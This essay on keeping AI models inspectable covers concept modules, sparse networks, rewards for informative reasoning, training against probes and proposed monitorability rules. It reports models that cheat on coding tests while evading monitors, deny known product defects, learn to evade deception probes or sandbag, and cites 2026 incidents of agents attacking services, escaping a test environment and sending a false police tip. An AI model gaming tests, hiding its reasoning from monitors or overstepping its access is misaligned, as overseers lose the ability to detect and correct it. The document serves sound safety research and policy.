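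A developer could go further and limit how much a model computes without writing. In *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, Karthik, Liza and colleagues propose teaching a model to stop computing early on tokens that are easy to predict. If a 48-layer model stops after 12 layers, the longest chain of hidden steps at that token falls to a quarter. They expect the model to write out more of its reasoning as a result. Recurrent depth does the opposite by adding hidden steps.

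### Building named concepts into a model

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for a model's concepts after training. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) instead choose the concepts beforehand and train the model to use them. Their company, Guide Labs, had a language model tag 44 million passages, then merged the tags into about 33,000 concepts, each with a name and a description. A smaller model then labeled more than a trillion tokens of training text with these concepts.

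The concepts enter the model just before its final step, which turns the last activation into a score for each possible token. A concept module rewrites that activation as a sum:

activation = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Each concept has its own direction, which the module multiplies by a number between 0 and 1 for how active the concept is. During training, the model also learns about three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones, to hold whatever the library lacks. The remainder is what neither kind captures. Because the final step only multiplies and adds, every token's score splits exactly into contributions from these parts. At most 160 concepts are active at a time in the finished model, so a person can read the breakdown.

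In the loan example, a score of 5 for "deny" might consist of 2 from "high debt", 1 from "group G", 1.5 from unnamed concepts and 0.5 from the remainder. Setting the group concept to zero lowers the score to 4. That concept's contribution is part of the score and would be zero if the final step ignored the concept. With a probe, the inspector would still have to find out whether the model uses what the probe detects.

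However, the split is exact only for that final step. The earlier layers are those of an ordinary transformer, and they could use an applicant's group to decide that the debt is "high". The breakdown would then attribute the denial to debt. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model. They also describe a related problem called leakage, in which a concept labelled "sports" might carry hidden information about gender. If a developer penalised a model for using the group concept, training could make leakage worse by moving the group information into a concept with a different label.

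The labels also describe what a passage is about, not what the model is trying to do, so a concept for deception might activate on a spy novel but stay inactive while the model misleads a user.

### How Steerling did

Guide Labs used this method to train Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 1.35 trillion tokens. Steerling is a diffusion model, which starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in over many steps. Because Steerling was trained on text with missing tokens, inspectors can compare a prompt with a partly blank version without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

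To find out whether the concept module costs more as models grow, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of compute. They did this for diffusion models and for ordinary ones that predict the next token, and fitted the curve

loss = L∞ + A/P^α + B/D^β

where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L∞ is the loss that would remain however large both became. The other letters are fitted constants.

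The module makes up about 89% of the parameters when the rest of the model has 10 million, but only 4% in Steerling. Loss fell slightly faster with compute in models with the module, which would eventually make them the better models if the trend held. Madsen and colleagues suspect instead that the curve looks steeper because the fixed library raises the loss of the smallest models. The fits are therefore evidence against a steeply growing penalty in this range, but the same bias could hide a slowly growing one. The 90% interval for L∞ in the diffusion models with the module runs from about 0.1 to 2.5, so extrapolating much further would be unwise. Steerling's actual loss was 2.72, compared with a forecast of 2.61.

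Four metrics track interpretability. The forecasts below come from the smaller models and use only the amount of compute:

| Metric | Better if | Forecast | Steerling before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss: errors in detecting labelled concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss: overlap between named and unnamed concepts | Lower | 2.16 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
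| Concept contribution: share of the score that comes from concepts | Higher | 0.915 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Concept alignment: fit between a concept's name and the words it promotes, from 1 to 5 | Higher | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

In the smaller models all four improved with compute, which is encouraging because features found after training tend to become harder to recover as models grow. A concept loss of 0.002 is close to what a module could score without distinguishing between concepts. If ten of the 33,000 concepts apply to a passage, a module that gave every concept the same low probability would score about 0.003. Concept contribution includes the unnamed concepts, so a value of 0.876 does not mean that people can name 88% of what drives the output. Madsen and colleagues could have raised this metric to 1 by removing the remainder, but they kept the remainder because the model performed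 noticeably worse without it.

Independence loss is the most troubling of the four. It rose sharply in the last third of the main training run, which had not happened in the small test runs. Further training brought it down, but instruction training then raised it by 85%. Later training can therefore weaken even a property that developers build into a model. The forecast for independence loss is also unreliable. A fit that treats parameters and tokens separately matched the smaller models better and predicted 0.62, so whether Steerling did better or much worse than forecast depends on the formula.

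Guide Labs designed the metrics and ran the tests itself. It trained the model directly to score well on three of the four metrics, and a language model rated the fourth, concept alignment. None of the four metrics measures how often an inspector would find a planted behaviour.

Steering is a more practical test, because strengthening a concept should make the model write about it. At first this worked badly for less frequent concepts, and roughly a third of them never activated, however strong the steering. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to steering, and its combined score for relevance and fluency rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. Before that training, naming the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16.

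On seven benchmarks Steerling averaged 51.6%, about 11% below the average of six open models of similar size. After instruction training it was 26% below five such models on a different set of benchmarks. The six models in the first comparison used 2 to 16 times as much training compute as Steerling, so the module can't explain the whole gap. A fairer test would compare Steerling with an otherwise identical model trained on the same data without the module. Steerling is also far smaller than a frontier model, and nobody knows whether a library of 33,000 topics would suit a model that plans and acts over several days.

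### Networks with few connections

The concept module leaves most of the network opaque. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to simplify the whole network. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron connected to only a few others.

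They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while preserving its performance on that task. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and nine connections. One component detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

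Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict a failure. One model computed how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the text so far. If two brackets each contribute 1, the average is 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.01 over 200. The researchers expected the model to get the nesting depth wrong in long lists, and it did. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure is better evidence of understanding than giving a feature a plausible label.

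Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. They struggled to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect sparse models to ever reach frontier capability. They worked out three circuits by hand, and each took about a day even though the tasks were simple.

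Sparse models may be more useful as instruments for studying ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that convert the activations of one into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and converted that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. They suggest building such a sparse model only for an important set of cases, such as deception, which would require much less compute than explaining everything a frontier model does. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights in sparse models have a meaning of their own, while most in ordinary models do not.

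### Rewarding informative reasoning

Bakker and Anwar leave the network's design unchanged and add a training stage that rewards reasoning that lets a reader predict the output. They measure this predictability with mutual information, written I(O; Z | X), which is how much reading the chain of thought Z reduces uncertainty about the output O for someone who already knows the prompt X.

Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug half the time and games the tests the other half. Before reading the agent's reasoning, an inspector has 1 bit of uncertainty about which it will do, as with a coin toss. If the reasoning always reveals the answer, the mutual information between the reasoning and the action is 1 bit. If the reasoning reads the same either way, the mutual information is 0. If the reasoning points to the right action 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information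 is about 0.53 bits.

In training, the model answers each prompt several times, and each answer earns

reward = [ln(probability of the output after its own reasoning) − ln(average probability of the output after each sampled reasoning)] / length of the output

With two samples, an output might have a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the other sample's reasoning. The average is 0.5, so the reward before dividing by length is ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the output is equally likely after both, the reward is zero. The calculation needs no labels or monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

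A high score doesn't guarantee that people can read the reasoning. The agent could begin with "First" whenever it is about to fix the bug and "To begin" whenever it is about to game the tests. The mutual information would be 1 bit, but a monitor would notice nothing. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* finds that some mutual information is necessary but not sufficient for monitoring. To discourage codes like this, Bakker and Anwar penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given text. They also cap the reward for the most informative quarter of the samples, so that the model has to improve its less informative reasoning.

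They tested the method on three models that had become harder to monitor for different reasons:

| Cause of the loss | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Training to shorten the reasoning | A judge's rating of the reasoning had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 | 56% of the loss recovered, with 80% of the saved tokens kept |
| Training against a monitor | The model cheated on 86.3% of coding problems, and a monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating | It cheated on 26.6%, and the monitor caught 37.4% |
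| Training on documents about monitoring | The model denied a product's known defects in 55.6% of cases, and a monitor caught 39.5% of these | It denied them in 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% |

Undetected cheating in the coding test fell from about 85% to 17% of solutions, and undetected denials fell from about 34% to 2% of cases. Without the penalty against private codes, the coding monitor caught more of the remaining cheating but wrongly flagged 20% of the other solutions instead of 4%, and the model solved fewer problems correctly.

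Bakker and Anwar overstate the method's success when they write that it recovers most or all of the lost monitorability. On competition maths, which the repair did not train on, it recovered only 24% of the loss from shortening. The coding monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating. Much of the improvement came from better behaviour rather than more openness, since the share of correct solutions rose from 11% to 49%. A developer therefore can't assume that the method would expose a model that kept misbehaving.

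The training also seems to make activations easier to read. On three safety benchmarks, probes became three to nine percentage points more accurate at predicting whether a response would be unsafe. However, all three degraded models were made deliberately, and Bakker and Anwar did not test whether the benefits survive further training or pressure to evade a monitor.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) rewards monitorability more directly. The model earns 4 points when a judge reading its reasoning correctly detects a behaviour, 0 when the judge correctly clears the model, and −2 when the judge is wrong. Because the training relies on one judge, the model might learn to satisfy that judge without becoming clearer to anyone else. The model can also earn more by misbehaving openly than by behaving well, so the training cases need careful design. The reward does not protect the model's accuracy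 on ordinary tasks.

### Should developers train against their probes?

A probe could also supply part of the reward, for example by penalising an agent whenever its activations look deceptive. The main objection is that the probe's readings would then no longer be independent evidence.

Suppose 20 of 100 training runs would produce a deceptive agent, and a probe not used in training would detect 18 of them. If the developer instead trains all 100 agents against the probe, perhaps 12 of the 20 become honest and eight learn to evade it. There are fewer deceptive agents, but the probe misses all eight, when it would otherwise have missed only two. Supporters of a ban on such training would give up the 12 improvements so that the probe can still detect most deceptive agents.

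The warning is only that useful if the developer does more than retrain until the probe stops flagging the agent, because doing so would also select for agents that the probe misses. The case for a ban is strongest when developers can use the warning to find and fix the cause, such as a faulty reward.

The argument for limited use starts with flaws that don't show in the output. If an honest agent and a deceptive one produce the same work, a reward based on the work can't favour the honest one, but a reward based on activations might. Held-out detectors can then check the result. In the example, a second probe that catches half of the evaders would leave four undetected, still more than the original two. It would do worse if the developer had fitted it to the same examples at the same layer, because an agent that learned to evade the first probe would probably evade the second too. To be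 useful, a held-out detector therefore has to differ from the training probe in its examples, layer or method.

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) tested training against a deception probe on models that could cheat by writing the expected test results into their code. The training produced honest models when the probe penalty and the penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour were both strong enough. With weaker penalties, models could keep cheating undetected by the probe.

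This result counts against the view that training on a probe always teaches evasion. It doesn't help much with unknown flaws, because the researchers knew what cheating looked like and could check which models were honest. Without such labels, a developer can't tell whether its penalties were strong enough. It therefore seems reasonable to train on probes for specific flaws that the developer can check for in some other way, but not on any detector that the developer's safety claim relies on.

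### The price of inspectability

| Approach | Known cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Lost training signals and forgone designs, which nobody has measured publicly | Frontier models |
| Concept module | 4% of parameters, the compute for labelling, and an unknown part of the benchmark gap | 8 billion parameters |
| Sparse weights | 100 to 1,000 times as much compute | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
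| Reward for informative reasoning | An extra training stage and often longer reasoning | About 120 billion parameters |

Labelling the text for a concept module probably takes little compute compared with training the model. Guide Labs' labelling model has about 0.6 billion weights. At two operations per weight per token, reading 1.24 trillion tokens takes about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, or 2% of the compute used to train Steerling. Other developers could reuse the library of concepts.

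*Monitoring Monitorability* found longer reasoning easier to monitor, but the extra tokens take compute and time with every answer. In one of Bakker and Anwar's tests, on ethical judgements, their training lengthened the reasoning from about 35 sentences to 78. Suppose a developer can get the same answer from a model with 40 billion weights that writes 1,000 tokens or from a more readable one with 10 billion weights that writes 5,000. The smaller model needs 25% more compute for each answer, and its users wait for five times as many tokens.

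Some training choices also trade readability for performance. According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can make models easier to monitor. But allowing longer contexts in that training may reduce this gain, even when it improves performance.

The developer pays for training once, but the cost of running a model grows with use, so customers will probably face higher prices or slower answers. Much of the benefit goes to people who neither build nor buy the model but could suffer if it failed unnoticed. If only one developer accepts these drawbacks, it therefore risks losing customers to competitors.

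For frontier models, the biggest drawback of staying inspectable may be the performance a developer gives up by rejecting a more opaque design, such as one that reasons or stores its memories in numbers rather than text. Measuring that loss would require training both versions at a large scale. Only a few companies can afford to do this, and they have a commercial interest in the result.

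## What would a requirement to stay inspectable demand of developers?

Developers could accept the burdens of inspectability more easily if their competitors had to follow the same rule. The rule has to be specific enough for an outsider to tell when a developer has broken it. It needs to specify which property to measure, how to measure it and at what fixed times, what threshold to meet, and what happens if a developer fails. Someone outside the company also needs enough access to check the result.

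### A vague duty and a testable one

Suppose a law requires developers to "maintain transparency" into how their models reason. One company's coding agent writes a fluent paragraph before every action but omits its real reasons. Another's writes terse notes that reveal every shortcut it takes. The first company could claim to comply, while the second might seem not to. A regulator could hardly prove either impression wrong, because the law doesn't specify who should be able to find out what about a model's reasoning.

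A testable rule for the same kind of agent might look like this:

| Element | Rule for a coding agent |
|---|---|
| Property | A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and actions can tell when the agent sabotages its work |
| Measure | Recall on 400 planted cases the developer has not seen, at a false positive rate of 1%, using the same monitor for every version |
| Threshold | The 95% interval for recall lies entirely above 80% |
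| Times | At fixed points in training, before staff use the agent, before release, and after every update to the weights |
| Consequence | Until a version passes, the developer can't count the monitor as a safeguard, and a person has to approve every change the agent makes |
| Verifier | An outside team writes the cases and runs them on the version in use |

If the monitor catches 340 of the 400 cases, its recall is 85%, and the lower end of the interval is

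0.85 − 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15/400) ≈ 0.815

so the agent passes. With 34 catches in 40 cases, recall would still be 85%, but the lower end would be about 0.74 and the agent would fail. Setting the threshold this way makes the developer responsible for producing enough evidence.

The right threshold depends on how people use the agent. Suppose it makes a million changes a year, and one in 100,000 is sabotage. A monitor with 80% recall would miss two of the ten bad changes. That may be tolerable for a shopping website but not for software that controls a power station.

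A regulator that requires each version to be almost as inspectable as the last still needs to set a fixed minimum, because small losses add up. If each release may lose five percentage points of recall, six releases can lower it from 90% to 60% without breaking the rule.

The same elements would work for activations. The property could be that a probe not used in training the model detects sabotage, and the measure could be the probe's recall after it is retrained on each version of the model. Retraining the probe keeps a developer from failing the test because of drift that is easy to repair.

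### Choosing the property

A law that used the word "monitorability" without defining it would let the developer choose which property to meet. On 2 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published two definitions. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines it as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system. If a research agent did honest work by a method nobody understood, but monitors would still catch it cheating, it would be monitorable in the second sense but not fully in the first.

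OpenAI's definition refers to what monitors can detect from a model's reasoning and actions. A developer could do well by that definition without ever examining the model's activations, so a rule meant to keep a model's internals readable has to mention those internals.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes a two-part safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The developer first shows that the model lacks dangerous capabilities when it works without a chain of thought, then shows that monitoring would detect any dangerous capability that the chain of thought makes possible.

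Both parts can be tested, and a model can fail the first even if everything it writes is honest. The threshold for the first part has to be strict because an agent can try many times. If a model can carry out a dangerous task silently in 1% of attempts, 1,000 attempts would produce about ten successes with no reasoning for a monitor to read.

### Legal duties and accountability

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to assess and report catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). A duty like this can cover inspectability when developers cite it as evidence of safety. A company that reports low risk because its monitors would catch a rogue agent is making a testable claim about monitorability. But it may be hard to trace who is responsible for that claim, since researchers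 at the University of Oxford and SaferAI found no person or team named in the public record as responsible for the assessment.

In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) make the broader legal argument that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability and that developers should not gain capability at the expense of scrutability. They begin with the incidents of 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a software service, in May, and independent researchers discovered the attack only months later. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department. Google's Gemini broke out of a third party's testing environment and hacked several companies.

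Developers could be harder to hold accountable if their agents' reasoning can't be inspected, because many legal rules depend on what people knew, intended or could have foreseen. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR could explain the agents' motive because the agents had written it down. If the next agents don't write down their motives, a court may have a log of what they did but only the developer's account of why. An injured company would struggle to show that the developer had rewarded similar behaviour in training or had ignored signs of it.

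Legislators could respond by making developers liable for the harm their agents cause regardless of why the agents acted, as the law in many places does for the keepers of dangerous animals. Hugging Face then wouldn't have to prove anything about the agents' reasoning. But strict liability doesn't help people who never learn that an agent harmed them, for example because its sabotage looked like an ordinary software bug. The accountability argument is therefore strongest for the same hidden harms that make inspection useful for safety.

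Courts may soon have to address some of these questions. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to

OpenAI published its guidelines for reinforcement learning, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, in September 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several that affect inspectability. Automated graders should not see a model's reasoning. Developers should store agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them, and run a live monitor with high recall that can pause a training run. They should also track whether models recognise tests, and set "specific blocking thresholds".

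Those thresholds come closest to a testable requirement because they combine a named property with a level at which work stops, but "high recall" would need a number before an outsider could check it. The guidelines don't cover the use of models inside or outside the company, and OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". The guidelines are best read as good practice that OpenAI may later turn into a commitment.

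According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Falling short of safety standards can delay a model, as when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet them.

But the review judges whether the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, so a strong sandbox could make up for a poor monitorability score. This is sensible if the aim is overall safety, but inspectability could decline over several releases while every model passes. The people who can overrule the decision, a safety advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, also belong to the organisation under review.

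OpenAI has made the decline easier to see by publishing monitorability results in its system cards. It added results from its full set of tests to the existing cards for o3, GPT-5 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking, which gives outsiders a baseline. It has also released tests that other developers can run on their own models, although some of the tests rely on private or restricted data.

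Anthropic's goal for 2027, that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems, concerns internals more directly. To judge whether Anthropic has met it, an outsider would need to know which problems count and what detection rate Anthropic considers reliable.

### How much access an outside verifier needs

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It says they can receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and records from its monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

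Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six from Apollo will spend four months testing four claims, including that the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion would be detectable. This is close to the kind of claim a testable requirement needs. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse model internals mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Zvi thinks this looks much like contract work, so the assessment that focuses on internals is the least like an independent audit.

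Apollo's publication rights are fairly strong. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but can't remove a finding for being unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish something it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal, so readers would at least know that something was missing. Transluce's arrangement is narrower. It lasts six weeks, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

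OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, saying that the agreements fall short of that. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, and only two seem able to talk to its employees. OpenAI replies that no standard for such assessments exists yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not already approved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams.

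How much these limits matter depends on what the verifier has to establish. The outside team mostly needs to run its own cases on the right version of the model to measure recall for the coding agent. To check a probe, it also needs activations and enough of the training records to confirm that the developer kept the probe out of training, but neither task requires reading employees' messages.

If a requirement has a consequence for failing a test, a verifier would also need to check whether the developer acted on the failure. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff saw a warning and let the run continue, and a verifier looking only at the model would have missed that decision. Zvi points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Internal messages would be some of the best evidence for such a check.

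Developers have good reason to keep model weights confidential, because a leaked copy would be valuable to competitors and dangerous in the wrong hands. But verifiers can run their tests on the developer's computers without taking a copy. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that verifiers could also check facts about a model's design without seeing it, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. This depends on employees speaking freely, and OpenAI's recent dismissal of three safety researchers over information sharing may discourage them, whether or not it was justified.

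### Recommended rules

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, recommends four norms for chains of thought in its *Issue Brief* (2026). It says developers should publish monitorability scores, use them to guide decisions about data and design, avoid training the reasoning to look nice, and prefer designs that have to reason in text until interpretability offers similar insight. For example, developers might turn down a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible.

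These norms name a property and call for a measure, but they leave developers a lot of freedom. Two of them apply only "all else equal", and the Forum adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. A developer could adopt an opaque design and still claim to have followed the advice, because it had judged the gain larger than the loss.

The Forum doesn't recommend making internal chains of thought public, because this would pressure developers to tidy them up. A legislator who wants transparency could easily make the mistake of requiring developers to publish the raw reasoning, which could make it less informative. Publishing a score and letting verifiers read the reasoning in private avoids much of that pressure.

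Redwood Research's September 2026 proposal is more exact, although it sets no threshold. Companies would report the opaque serial depth of all their near-frontier models about every six months, and outside parties would verify the reports. "Near-frontier" means any general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. The definition includes internal prototypes because a company can abandon a design more easily before building a product on it.

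To reveal less about its designs, a company could report depth as a multiple of an open model's depth. It might say that most of its models are 1.5 times as deep and one prototype is 12 times as deep. An outside evaluator would check statements like the one OpenAI's chief scientist made about the depth of its current models.

Companies could instead compare how a design change affects a model's overall ability with how it affects the model's ability without written reasoning. Suppose the two have usually risen by equal amounts on a common scale. If a new design adds three points to overall ability and nine to ability without written reasoning, it has disproportionately strengthened hidden reasoning.

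Redwood Research also wants companies to publish a policy that says which designs they consider risky, what evidence would make such a design acceptable, and how they would weigh monitorability against performance. That evidence could come from stress tests in which researchers try to get a model to complete a forbidden side task without a monitor noticing. They would start with a simple prompt, then optimise it, and then fine-tune the model, partly in case it had been deliberately underperforming. Unlike a single score, the results would show how quickly monitorability declines as these attempts get stronger.

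A government can also influence developers as a customer. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends that US agencies fund interpretability research, sign research agreements with companies, and prefer interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes work. An agency would count the risk of not understanding a system as part of its cost. If an opaque system costs $10 million and a more interpretable one $11 million, an agency that values the opaque system's extra risk at $2 million would buy the more interpretable one.

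This would reward inspectability without prohibiting anything, but agencies would need a way to rank systems. According to the memo itself, ranking is difficult today and standard metrics may be premature.

### When the measures are immature

The most serious practical difficulty for any threshold is that the measures are immature. In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published *NIST AI 800-4*, a report on monitoring AI systems after deployment. According to ExecutiveGov, the obstacles it identifies include a lack of widely accepted standards for monitoring tools, system logs scattered across different infrastructure, and too few qualified specialists. The report covers topics from service reliability to effects on society, so these obstacles aren't specific to inspecting a model's reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute also cautions in its primer that many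 monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

A bad threshold could do harm. If a law had tied a consequence to OpenAI's faulty sandbagging score, the company might have had to stop a training run because of a false alarm.

If developers wait for better measures, nobody will be able to say later how much inspectability was lost in the meantime. Using the UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that monitoring depends on in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They found many of them weakening, some faster than they had expected.

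Requiring disclosure without setting a passing threshold is a reasonable first step. Developers would have to measure specified properties at set times and publish the results, along with the method, the number of cases and the error rates. A flawed test would then cause confusion but wouldn't stop a release. After several generations of models, regulators could compare the scores with what went wrong in use, and use that comparison to choose a threshold.

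Disclosure alone may change little if customers care more about performance. Regulators could strengthen it by requiring each developer to set and publish a threshold for every safety claim, and penalising any that keep making a claim after missing its threshold. Regulators would only have to check whether a developer had met the threshold it chose, not decide what level of recall is safe. Some developers would choose low thresholds, but those thresholds would be public.

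### Scores that developers learn to raise

Once a release depends on a score, a developer has a reason to raise the score, even in ways that don't make the model more inspectable. An honest developer can do this just by picking the best-scoring version. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, and the monitor's true recall is 78% on all of them. In a test of 400 cases, the best version would score about 82% on average by chance alone, and would appear to meet an 80% threshold. The example rule would usually prevent this because it requires the whole 95% interval to lie above 80%, but it becomes less reliable as the number of versions grows.

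Training is a bigger risk, because a model can learn to satisfy the official monitor but no other. Verifiers can make this harder by writing new cases for each test, limiting how often a developer may retake it, and keeping a second monitor secret. If the score rises with the official monitor but not with the secret one, the model has probably adapted to the test. These precautions hide parts of the test from developers, so developers should be able to appeal a result to an independent reviewer.

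### If one developer gives up inspectability

Suppose two developers each earn 10 units of profit while both use designs that reason in text. If only one switches to a more capable but opaque design, it earns 13 and the other earns 6. If both switch, neither has an advantage and both need extra safeguards, so each earns 9. Each developer earns more by switching, whatever its competitor does, but when both switch, each earns less than if neither had. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that commercial pressure could remove the opportunity to monitor models' reasoning.

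Real companies have more to consider than these numbers include. A developer that can't inspect its agents may have more incidents, and OpenAI's pauses and delays after the summer of 2026 show that incidents can be expensive. An opaque design might also offer only a small advantage. But a company that expects a large advantage, and expects others to take it first, has little reason to hold back alone.

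Developers could change this by each agreeing to keep opaque serial depth below some multiple of an open model's for as long as the others did. Each would need to be able to check that the others were complying, so verified reports are useful even before anyone agrees on a limit. OpenAI says its work with outside assessors supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026. Those assessments could include a shared measure of inspectability.

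Voluntary agreements don't bind companies that stay out of them, and an agreement between competitors not to use a technology could raise problems under competition law. Legislation would avoid both problems within one country. It would have less effect on developers elsewhere, unless it also applied to the models they sell in that country.
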